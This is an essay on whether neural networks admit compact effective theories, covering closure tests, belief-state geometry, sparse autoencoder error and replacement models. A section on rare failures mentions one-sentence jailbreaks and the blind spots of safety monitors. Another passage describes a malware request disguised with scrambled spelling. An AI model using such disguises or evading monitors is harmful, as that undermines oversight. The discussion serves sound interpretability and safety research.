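The economist Friedrich Hayek thought some of the difficulty was permanent. In *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964), he argued that theories of complex systems can predict patterns but not particular events. One of his examples was the theory of natural selection. Biologists cannot use it to predict which species will exist in a million years, but they would have to give it up if horses began to give birth to winged foals.

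Pattern predictions are harder to refute than exact ones, and Hayek accepted this as unavoidable in understanding complex systems. The introduction to a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena* suggests that pattern predictions can be easier to refute than he thought. A theorist who can't predict a chaotic system's path may still predict where the boundary between orderly and chaotic behaviour lies, and an experimenter can test that number. Similarly, theory predicts that the sharpness of a network's loss will settle near 2/η without predicting any individual weight.

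Part of Hayek's pessimism does not apply to neural networks. In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall separates two difficulties in Hayek's account. One is that we cannot hope to collect enough data to fill in a model of something like an economy, and the other concerns the theoretical models themselves. Researchers can record every weight of a network, so they mainly face the second difficulty.

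Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even the designers of a network, with full access to its training, may not understand how it learns. They attribute this opacity to three properties of training: sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback, and sensitivity to the training data. Since removing these properties would change how networks learn, they conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

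Sensitivity and feedback don't rule out a small set of variables, however. The mean-field magnet has both, yet one equation gives the size of its final magnetization. A theorist who doesn't know the exact starting weights of Saad and Solla's student network can still predict that its units will specialize, and can predict the level of the error on the plateau before that. This is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense. The dependence on training data is harder to dismiss, because the data may contain millions of unrelated facts.

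### The tiger

A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* asked whether field theory assumes that networks are fairly homogeneous, with much less differentiation than a living organism. The commenter imagined a tiger divided into tiny cubes, with a complete chemical record of every cube over time but the cubes' positions shuffled. Could a physicist's method get beyond the tiger's overall thermodynamics and discover its tissues? Could it put the tiger back together? The commenter doubted that any existing interpretability method would get far.

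Swapping two molecules of the same gas changes nothing, but swapping a piece of a tiger's heart for an equal piece of its liver kills the tiger, even though its bulk composition stays the same. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) raise the same objection to comparing brains with gases. Gas atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

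But a single variable can describe matter whose parts differ. In some magnets, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. When these magnets are cold, their spins form a chequerboard of up and down, and the average spin is zero, as it is in a hot magnet. Reversing the sign of every second spin before averaging gives 1 for a perfect chequerboard and about 0 for a disordered magnet. To calculate this variable, a physicist has to know which spins to reverse.

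The number of variables grows with the number of distinct roles. On the plateau in Saad and Solla's calculation, two numbers describe the student, because all the R values are equal and so are all the Q values. After the units specialize symmetrically, describing the student takes four numbers: a unit's overlap with its own teacher unit, with the other teacher unit, with itself, and with the other student unit. The same four would be enough for 50 student units that specialized in step, each matching its own teacher unit, but we would need up to 2,500 R values and 1,275 Q values if each unit developed at its own pace.

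In reply to the commenter, Vaintrob wrote that he and Greenspan don't want to assume homogeneity. He conceded that physicists' success with impure materials, his model for networks, is "not on the level of tigers". But that success is a counterexample to the claim that physics works only for uniform matter. The number of variables needed depends on how many roles a network contains. Mele and colleagues' 30 neurons fell into two groups, but Gordon and colleagues got 510 clusters of tokens from even a tiny language model. Researchers do have one advantage over someone with a shuffled tiger, because a network's weights record which units connect to which.

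### A million unrelated facts

Even a network with few kinds of parts might need a long description because it has learned so much. Lillicrap and Kording use games to illustrate this. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. If a plausible game has up to 800 moves, with 100 options at each move, there are about 10^1600 such games, and a rule that eliminates half of them still leaves about 10^1599.7.

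On one view, the useful rules for Go are heavy-tailed, meaning that the less important ones together still matter a great deal. If a million rules matter and the kth most important contributes in proportion to 1/k, the top ten account for about 20 per cent of the total and the top thousand for 52 per cent. If each rule instead contributed half as much as the one before it, the top ten would account for 99.9 per cent.

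The same may be true of knowledge in general. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle implies these facts. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that people recognize about 30,000 categories of objects and know far more than a few bytes about each. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks that classify ImageNet photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

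Suppose a network could have learned either answer to each of a million unrelated yes-or-no questions. Ten variables, each stored in 32 bits, have 2^320 possible combinations of values, so however we choose them, they can guarantee a correct record of at most 320 of the network's answers. A description that gives all the answers must contain at least a million bits.

The argument depends on the word "unrelated". A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, but the rule for addition replaces the whole table. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), models generalize to the extent that they learn such structure, which takes fewer bits to state than the observations. Simon and colleagues add that no single learning method can generalize on completely arbitrary data. The success of networks on text, images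 and sound therefore implies that these data share regularities.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) gives a more general reason for pessimism. A network with N possible internal states has 2^N possible properties, because a property can apply to any subset of the states. For ten units that are either on or off, N is 1,024, and there are only enough descriptions of up to 1,000 binary digits for about one property in eight million. But training doesn't choose properties at random, so the ones a network uses could be among the few with short descriptions. Some of them might have a short mathematical description even if no human word fits.

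Generalization shortens the description, but facts about balloons remain. Another reply is that a theory can take these facts as data, as Newton's theory of gravitation does with the initial positions of the planets, so its law can be short even when the list of data is long.

A variation on the magnet shows how this might work. Each of 10,000 sites is randomly assigned a direction, ξ = +1 or −1. The energy of two neighbouring spins is low if both match their assigned directions or both oppose them, and high otherwise. The average spin is then close to zero at any temperature. But the average of ξ·s over all sites, M, satisfies the same mean-field equation as before, M = tanh(Tc·M/T), and settles at 0.71 or −0.71 when T = 0.8 Tc. This single variable obeys a short law, but its definition contains 10,000 arbitrary signs. John Hopfield's 1982 memory network combines many such lists of signs,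 one for each stored pattern, and physicists describe what it recalls with one variable per pattern.

Lillicrap and Kording propose a similar division of brains and networks into compact principles and incompressible data, and recommend studying the principles instead of the trained weights. A researcher can write down a network's architecture, loss function and learning rule in a few pages of code, and point to the dataset for the rest. This description is complete, but an effective theory also has to save work, and the description saves none if the only way to find out what the network does is to train it.

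Whether a small set of variables will suffice depends on how much of the dataset the prediction needs. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset an "undeniably non-compact component" and asks whether a set of sufficient statistics could replace it. Simon and colleagues think that models often learn from a small set of such statistics, but they list finding these statistics as an open problem. For Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, the modes and their strengths are known to be enough.

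The seven overlaps predict the average error of Saad and Solla's student network, but they don't determine its answer to a particular input. That requires all the student's weights or, once it has learned the task, the teacher's. The reply therefore succeeds for laws of learning and for average performance. Predicting every answer still requires the facts left out of the law to be supplied as data, so the whole description isn't short.

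### A phrase that changes the output

A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* worried instead about rare failures. If a one-sentence rhyme can jailbreak a leading model, getting it to ignore its safety training, then a single variable averaged over millions of parameters is "by construction, blind" to the event that matters. The commenter expects alignment failures to be narrow exploits or odd correlations more often than a gradual drift past some threshold.

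A small set of variables clearly will not suffice if the variables are averages over inputs. If a phrase occurs in one prompt in a million and raises a harm score from 0 to 1, it raises the average score by only 0.000001. A researcher who tests 10,000 random prompts will miss the phrase 99 per cent of the time.

An average over a network's parts is different, because one can compute it separately for each prompt. Magnetization is an average over every spin, yet a small field can reverse it. At T = 0.8 Tc, an opposing field of 0.07 Tc takes the mean-field magnet from +0.71 to −0.79. A trait direction likewise combines many activations into one number, and that number may jump when the prompt contains the rhyme, so "by construction" is too strong. However, the rhyme has to affect the chosen variable, and a researcher who monitors flattery may see no change when a model starts to give dangerous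 instructions. The monitor also can't detect the rhyme's effect until someone enters the rhyme.

A theory can rule out a phrase that nobody has tried only if it covers every possible input. The second law of thermodynamics, which the essay's author hopes to match, is similarly general and covers even machines that nobody has built. A theory of patterns can do the same if its prohibitions have no exceptions. In Saxe and colleagues' linear network, for example, p² − q² stays constant during training, where p is a mode's incoming weight and q is its outgoing weight. If p starts at 2 and q at 1, p² − q² is always 3, so p can never fall below √3, or about 1.73, whatever the training data.

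This shows that a short theory can cover rare cases, but nobody has a comparable law that rules out a harmful answer. Simon and colleagues' average-case laws are unlikely to provide one directly. Greenspan and colleagues' worst-case bounds might, though perhaps only with many variables. So far, the objection from rare failures applies to every variable that researchers have measured.

### Everything, or one behaviour

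Lillicrap and Kording argue against the possibility of a compact model that works for everything a brain or network does. They accept that a simplified model of human eye movements could make useful predictions, and that simple domains, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns, can be modeled well. Simon and colleagues don't aim for a complete description either. They compare one to a map as detailed as the world, which would be as large as the world and of little use.

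If a network has learned many unrelated facts, the counting argument rules out a small set of variables that predicts all of its behaviour. A small set may still be enough for some behaviours. For example, the length of a model's answers may depend on a few things, such as the type of question and the style of its training examples. But predicting whether its answer to each question is true could require accounting for everything the model has learned, even though the outcome is only a yes or no.

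Recognizing a dangerous request, like judging whether a statement is true, can take detailed knowledge, for example of chemistry or computer security. A researcher could still predict a refusal without that knowledge if the network's activations contain a direction that measures how dangerous a request seems, because the network has already done the recognizing. Similarly, a doctor can measure a fever with a thermometer without knowing how the infection caused it. But because the prediction depends on the network's internal state, the researcher must first run the network at least partway on each request.

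## Whether features are enough to predict what the network does next

Any description of a trained network in terms of features assumes closure, meaning that the features at one layer are enough to predict the features at the next layer, or the output. Layers play the role of time here. For example, a researcher who predicts a refusal from the activation along a "danger" direction partway through the network assumes that the other activations would not improve the prediction.

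### Four states and two blocks

A system with four states shows what closure requires. At each step, the system moves at random to another state or stays where it is. Group states 1 and 2 into block A, and states 3 and 4 into block B. Suppose the probability of moving to B is 0.3 from either state 1 or state 2, and the probability of moving to A is the same from state 3 as from state 4. Someone who knows only the current block can then predict the next block as well as someone who knows the exact state, so the blocks form a closed description.

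Now suppose the probability of a jump is 0.1 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2. If the two states are equally likely, the best forecast from the block alone is still 0.3, which is wrong for both states. The uncertainty about the next block is 0.88 bits, and knowing the exact state would reduce it by about 0.15 bits.

Watching only the blocks may not reveal the difference. Suppose that whenever the system enters A or stays there, it lands in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. It then jumps from A to B 30 per cent of the time, whatever came before, just as in the closed case, so no record of blocks, however long, is enough to distinguish the two systems. An experimenter can distinguish them by placing the system in state 2, which keeps it in A but raises the probability of a jump to 50 per cent.

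Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give a general definition. Let X be the microscopic process and Z a coarse description computed from it. Z has informational closure if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. With jump probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the right-hand side is larger. Z has causal closure if every microscopic difference that matters for Z's future is already visible in Z. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. They compare a closed description to software: the result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b, and not on what individual electrons in the computer are doing.

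Interpreting closure causally requires a complete record of the microscopic process, which is easier to get for a neural network than for a brain. A closed variable isn't necessarily interesting. For example, a variable that equals 1 in every state is closed, and so is a stream of noise that affects nothing else.

### Swapping activations

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to interpretability. A researcher proposes a high-level causal model, in effect a short algorithm, and states which activations correspond to each of its variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables and changing the corresponding activations have matching effects.

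Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. To test this, we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations for S with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

Testing closure also requires a swap that preserves the value of S. If we take the activations for S from a run that starts with 0 and 3, S is still 3 and the output should still be 6. Any other output would mean that these activations carry something about a and b besides their sum, and that later layers use it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes causal scrubbing as a check of this kind, which tests whether behaviour persists under interventions that leave the proposed variable fixed.

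Steering a model along a feature's direction changes the feature's value, which can show that the feature matters but not that the rest of the activations don't. Large language models rarely meet the matching criteria for causal abstraction exactly, so in practice researchers aim for approximate causal abstraction, which relaxes those criteria, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

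### Belief states

The best evidence for closed variables inside networks comes from artificial data whose hidden structure is known. In the earlier example, with jump probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, a system in block A might instead keep its exact state until it jumps. Each step without a jump would then make state 1 more likely, so an observer who starts with even odds should lower the forecast probability of a jump from 0.30 to 0.24 and then to 0.19. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states are a closed description, although the block alone is not. Anyone who knows these probabilities can make the best possible forecast and update them after the next observation without the earlier record.

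When hidden states generate visible symbols in this way, the process is a hidden Markov process, and the observer's list of probabilities, η, is a belief state. After the symbol x appears, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1).

Each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while producing x. The denominator, where 1 stands for a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

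*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who has seen nothing considers all three positions in the cycle equally likely and gives even odds for the next digit. Another observer, who has just seen 1 and then 0, can rule out one position but also gives even odds. If the next digit is 0, the second observer knows that a 1 must follow, while the first gives it a probability of two thirds. The next-digit forecast is therefore not a closed variable, since two observers with the same forecast can make different forecasts after seeing the same digit.

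Shai and colleagues asked whether a transformer would track the full belief state even though it is trained only to predict the next symbol. They trained one on Mess3, a process with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. They then recorded the 64 activations at the final layer for every possible input and used linear regression to look for a plane that matched the calculated beliefs. They found the fractal in that plane, and it had sharpened gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent, and shuffling the beliefs among the inputs destroyed the pattern.

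A process with 36 belief states was a stricter test, because many of these states give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between predictions. However, the researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to find the complete pattern. A network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol before the output layer.

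Regression can find information that the network never uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) notes that this experiment did not test the recovered directions causally and argues that ordinary probes, which are regressions of this kind, favour features that fail under intervention.

Later experiments added interventions and harder data. Belief states become very large when a process has several parts. Suppose two numbers describe what an observer knows about each of five independent parts. Tracking the parts separately takes ten numbers, but a joint description takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five such parts into a vocabulary of 432 tokens, so that nothing in the data marked the parts. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance in the network's activations, compared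 with predictions of 10 from the separate description and 135 from the joint one.

They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about the five parts, so ten numbers are no longer a closed summary. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With strong noise, they later added more dimensions and predicted better. The early network leaves out the coupling between parts, as Bohm and Pines's equation for electrons does, but here the omission makes predictions measurably worse.

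*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies parts that influence one another, such as two agents that each respond to the other's last action. It proves that an observer can still track each agent separately without losing information if the observer sees both agents' actions and starts with independent beliefs about them. A linear regression recovered the beliefs about each agent from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992.

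Replacing the activations that represent the belief about one agent with those from a different sequence closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original forecast and the forecast that the new belief implies. The rest of the activations still came from the original sequence, so they must have had little effect on the forecast. This is fairly direct evidence of closure, but the same intervention did not steer forecasts effectively for some of the other processes tested.

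In a version of the game of telephone with five agents, tracking the agents separately takes 40 dimensions, compared with up to 59,048 for tracking them jointly. With three or more agents, the networks' activations had nearly the same effective dimension as separate beliefs about the agents.

Results for pretrained language models are much weaker. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave such models sequences from hidden Markov processes. In one, OLMo-2-1B, a probe accurately recovered the correct belief, but intervening on it failed completely, even when the intervention replaced all the activations at that point. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for the triangles and higher-dimensional shapes that belief states should form. A group of features can produce such a shape merely by dividing up a range of contexts, so the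 paper also tested prediction and intervention, and only one cluster passed both tests.

The theory of belief states describes what an ideal predictor must keep track of. It does not predict how a trained network will generalize to sequences held out of training, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out. For ordinary text, nobody can calculate the belief states, because the process that generates the text is unknown.

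### Replacing activations with features

One way to measure how much of a language model's behaviour its learned features preserve is to replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. If the loss, measured in natural-logarithm units, rises by 0.1, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token falls by about 10 per cent.

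Another common measure is the share of variance that the autoencoder explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this measure can make a poor reconstruction look almost perfect. Language models have a few enormous activations, which put between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in middle layers along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reported score was 99.96 per cent, although the autoencoder missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

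Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards. This cut the error in the remaining directions by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested. Where one direction dominates, it also made the rise in loss from using the reconstruction up to 44 per cent smaller.

Even a fairer score would not establish closure. Reconstruction error averages over inputs and directions, giving most weight to the directions along which the activations vary most, but later layers may respond most strongly to other directions. A low average can also hide errors on individual inputs, just as the forecast of 0.3 for the four-state system was correct on average but wrong for each state in the block.

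Most layers of a transformer contain both attention heads and an MLP, a block of ordinary units that processes each position in the text separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features takes the activations at one layer as input and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They substituted these features for all the MLPs to build a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.

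The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token. Its top prediction matched the original model's on 50 per cent of prompts. The team excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, 50 per cent is low for variables that are supposed to stand in for the network.

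Errors accumulate because each layer works on the slightly inaccurate output of the layers before it. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs had an independent 4 per cent chance of changing the prediction, agreement would fall to about half.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still puts the figure for full replacement at about 50 per cent. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a replacement of a small model (0.6 billion weights), but on a narrow set of prompts, 50 for each stage of the memory tasks it studies. Such a score is evidence of closure only if the replacement runs without corrections from the original model.

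To explain the response to a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at their original values and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer. The resulting local replacement model matches the original exactly, but only because of these corrections. In diagrams of the computation, the corrections appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own. In one example, the team could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt through features, and the rest came from error nodes.

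Error nodes can sometimes leave nearly all of a computation unexplained, even on the kind of prompt an auditor would most want explained. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not find out what had caused the refusal.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the diagram also does not explain why an attention head attends to a particular word. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The diagram traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but omits the interesting part of the computation, which is that the head attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt".

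The active features may also be too few to predict what the network does next. In another of Haiku's circuits, features for known people and places suppress features that mean "can't answer". To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but millions of irrelevant features are inactive too.

The team also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. Replacement models with larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but the effects of perturbing them matched the original slightly less well, so better reconstruction did not bring these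 models closer to closure.

### What the features leave out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the part of the activations features leave unexplained, called the error vector, has a good deal of structure. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. This structure matters because features could still work as collective variables if the unexplained part were harmless noise.

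An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be predictable from the activations without being predictable from the features. If the features determined the error, they would contain all the information in the activations, and a researcher could correct the reconstruction from the features alone. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this across layers, since the outputs of autoencoders at earlier layers helped to reduce the nonlinear part of the error, the part that no linear function of the activations predicts. Giving the same autoencoder more computation to choose its active features barely reduced that part.

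Training autoencoders on a narrower subject reduces their reconstruction error but does not eliminate it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-9b with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialized autoencoders had a smaller error, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. Some of what the general-purpose autoencoders miss is therefore linear structure that they could capture by using their capacity better. The rest may be fundamentally different, and adding more features may not capture it.

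These results count against the simplest version of Vaintrob's proposal, which treats everything outside a few circuits as Gaussian noise. Errors that depend on the passage could shift the output in the same direction whenever a similar passage occurs, and averaging over such passages would not cancel them. The results don't measure how much of the error later layers use. A value-preserving swap could measure that by keeping the features from one passage, adding the error from another, and observing how the output changes.

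### Short proofs

A description should be compact as well as sufficient, and neither reconstruction scores nor swaps measure the two together. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how short a proof it makes possible. They write a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a proven lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a bound close to the real accuracy with little computation.

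They tried this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. If an attention head attends to the largest number and copies it to the output, a simplified proof would check about 2,000 pairs of numbers to confirm that attention favours the larger one, and 64 numbers to confirm that the network copies each correctly. It would also have to show that nothing else in the network can change the answer.

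Proving that an explanation predicts the network's output is hard because the explanation leaves out many small effects. Gross and colleagues call these effects structureless errors when no simpler description of them is available. Suppose there are 100 of them, each at most 0.01 in size. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1, in case they all have the same sign. If the correct answer leads by 0.5 before these effects are counted, the network will almost always be right, but the proof will fail.

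More understanding led to shorter proofs in these experiments, and the tightness of the bound could be used to grade an explanation. But the networks had only one layer and no MLPs, and the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies. They say a key obstacle is that structureless errors accumulate, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the approach, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and recommends the approach as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

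### Closure for one chosen behaviour

Proponents of a feature-based effective theory can reply that these tests are too strict. A theory needs closure only for the quantity it predicts, just as Greenspan and colleagues' guarantee applies to one observable at a time. An error that changes "big" to "large" would count against a replacement model but not against a theory that predicts only refusals.

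Rosas and colleagues' framework supports this reply. To predict a chosen variable Z, one can group all microscopic histories that imply the same future for Z, even if they differ in other ways. The resulting description is usually simpler than the one needed to predict the whole system.

Language models also provide some evidence for this. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a model's computation that a given input requires. They found that a sparse core in the early layers produces a rough prediction, and denser computation in later layers refines it. The amount of computation needed varied with the model's uncertainty. A theory of the rough prediction might therefore need far fewer variables than a theory of the exact one.

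Experiments on subject–verb agreement reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gave more mixed results. In Pythia-70M, circuits of about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the circuits that the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness score of only 0.21. Even for this narrow grammatical task, the features depended on error terms (the part of the activations that the features don't capture), which nobody had interpreted, and removing them severely disrupted the model.

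Observing less of a system can make its description more complicated. Ehrlich and colleagues hid the actions of one of two interacting agents from both the transformer and the ideal observer. The ideal observer needed 8 dimensions when everything was visible, but about 22 when one agent was hidden, because its beliefs about the two agents became entangled. In the trained networks, the number of dimensions needed for 95 per cent of the variance also rose, from 16 to 27 on average. A researcher who wants to predict less, such as only refusals, should therefore be careful about also observing less by discarding activations that seem unrelated.

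In a closure test for refusals, the researcher would choose the features and an acceptable error before the experiment. They would then hold the features constant, replace the remainder of the activations with the remainder from other prompts, and measure how much the probability of refusal changes. The other prompts should include unusual ones as well as typical ones, because the error nodes that dominated the scrambled malware request could have a large effect on refusal even if the remainder from ordinary prompts has almost none.

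## Whether features belong to the network or to the method that finds them

A set of features could pass a closure test for refusals and still depend heavily on the method that found it. A second researcher might train another sparse autoencoder on the same activations and get different features that pass the same test. Both sets would be useful for prediction, but it would be hard to argue that either consists of the network's own variables.

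Physicists face a similar problem when machine learning finds a quantity that predicts how a material behaves. Freeborn developed his test to distinguish effective variables from proxies in such cases. A variable is effective if its relation to the behaviour it is supposed to govern survives every change that the relevant theory counts as irrelevant. The variable's value can change. Magnetization, for example, varies with temperature but remains the right order parameter for a magnet.

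Good predictions show only that the relation holds under the changes researchers have observed, and more data of the same kind adds little. Freeborn therefore calls a variable certified only if there is good reason to expect the relation to hold across the whole range of irrelevant changes, with that range fixed in advance. A variable may be effective before anyone has certified it.

### A block-spin rule learned from samples

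Freeborn's example of a certified variable comes from the Ising model. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, gave a neural network samples of spins on a square lattice, but no energy function and no rule for grouping them. The network compressed a small block of spins into a new variable h. Its training maximized the mutual information between h and the distant environment E:

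I(h; E) = Σ p(h, e) log[p(h, e) / (p(h)·p(e))].

A buffer between the block and the environment excluded correlations that reach only the nearest spins. If h agrees with a distant spin 75 per cent of the time, and each is up half the time, h carries 0.19 bits of information about that spin, while a variable that records only local fluctuations carries none.

For a block of two by two spins, the network learned to weight all four equally, which is the familiar block-spin rule. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then coarse-grained lattices of 128 by 128 spins up to four times, and the network learned its rule afresh at each step. Lattices that started below the critical temperature moved towards order and the others towards disorder, which located the critical temperature to within 1 per cent. The steps also gave an estimate of the exponent ν in

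ξ ∝ |T − Tc|^−ν,

where ξ is the distance over which spins remain correlated. The estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. At the exact value, halving the distance to the critical temperature doubles ξ, while the estimate allows a factor anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2.

A harder test used dimers, tiles that each cover two neighbouring sites of a lattice. The network learned the correct large-scale variables, which are components of an effective electric field and look nothing like individual tiles. It also gave no weight to pairs of extra spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel had added as a regular but irrelevant pattern. A similar network, trained in the usual way to reproduce the distribution of the data, learned variables orthogonal to the correct ones. Interpretability research could have the same problem, because sparse autoencoders are also trained to reproduce their data.

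Freeborn gives three reasons for certifying the learned block spin. First, the theory of universality predicts which changes to a magnet are irrelevant near its critical point. Second, a later theorem connects the mutual-information objective to the quantities whose correlations fade most slowly with distance. Third, the method reproduces known results, including 1.00037 for a dimer quantity that should equal 1. None of these reasons requires recognizing the learned rule as a block spin. The certification is limited, so it is compatible with Kennedy's proof that majority voting in such blocks breaks down at low temperatures.

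### Softness in glass

When a liquid cools into a glass, its particles slow down enormously while their arrangement hardly seems to change. Most stay nearly still, and small groups occasionally rearrange. To predict which particles will move, physicists trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on descriptions of each particle's neighbourhood. Softness is the classifier's output,

S = w·F − b,

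where F lists the distances and angles among the neighbours, and training sets the weights w and the threshold b. According to Freeborn, about 90 per cent of the particles that were about to rearrange in one set of simulations had positive softness. Softness also appears to set the energy barrier ΔE that a particle has to cross, through the relation

P(rearrange) ∝ exp[Σ(S) − ΔE(S)/T],

where Σ is a contribution from entropy.

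Freeborn does not certify softness, despite this success. Physicists can calculate it but don't know which physical property it measures. More importantly, they have no agreed theory of glass from which to work out which changes in material, density or preparation should leave the relation intact. They could define the relation's range as all the systems in which softness works, but then the claim that it works across that range would be true by definition. Freeborn does not call softness a proxy either, because nobody has shown that it fails under a change that should be irrelevant.

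Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2024), in *Machine learning that predicts well may not learn the correct physical descriptions*, tested the procedure on a model with known barriers. Ten random inputs determined each particle's barrier, and four more had no effect. With a million training examples, the barriers inferred from softness matched the true ones. With 1,000 examples, the inferred barriers were nearly 15 per cent too low, yet the classifier was still right 94 per cent of the time, one point below its best score. The relation between softness, temperature and rearrangement also still looked correct.

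An error of this size matters when physicists extrapolate to other temperatures. According to the formula, a particle with a barrier of 2 rearranges 7.4 times less often at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Physicists who inferred a barrier of 1.7 would predict a factor of only 5.5.

In another experiment, Swain and colleagues replaced the four useless inputs with ten that were correlated with the real causes. The inferred barriers were too low even with a million examples, because the classifier gave weight to inputs that did not affect the barrier. Removing the least important inputs one by one helped identify the ten real causes, since the inferred barriers varied most when only those remained. Freeborn treats these results as evidence against inferring physical meaning from good prediction, but not as evidence that softness itself is a proxy.

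### Applying the criterion to features

Freeborn does not discuss sparse autoencoders, so applying the criterion to them goes beyond his argument. There is no agreed list of irrelevant changes, so each candidate has to be judged separately. Changing the random seed that sets a dictionary's starting weights is the strongest candidate, because the seed has nothing to do with the network under study. Changing the dictionary's size is more debatable, since a larger dictionary might show the network at a finer scale. Rewording an input should leave a feature unchanged only if the feature is supposed to represent meaning rather than, for example, capital letters.

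Changing the autoencoder's seed or size tests the evidence that a direction is a feature, while rewording the input tests the feature's relation to what it supposedly represents. Suppose that pushing the activations along some direction makes a model more likely to mention Einstein. That effect remains whatever a second autoencoder finds, because training an autoencoder does not alter the model. But a great many of a model's infinitely many directions affect its output, and researchers who call one a feature usually mean that it is one of the units in which the model computes. If their main evidence for this is that an autoencoder picked it out, that evidence becomes much weaker when another run picks out something else.

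### Changing the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each had about 32,000 features. They paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its members had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the direction that detects the feature and in the direction that writes it back into the activations.

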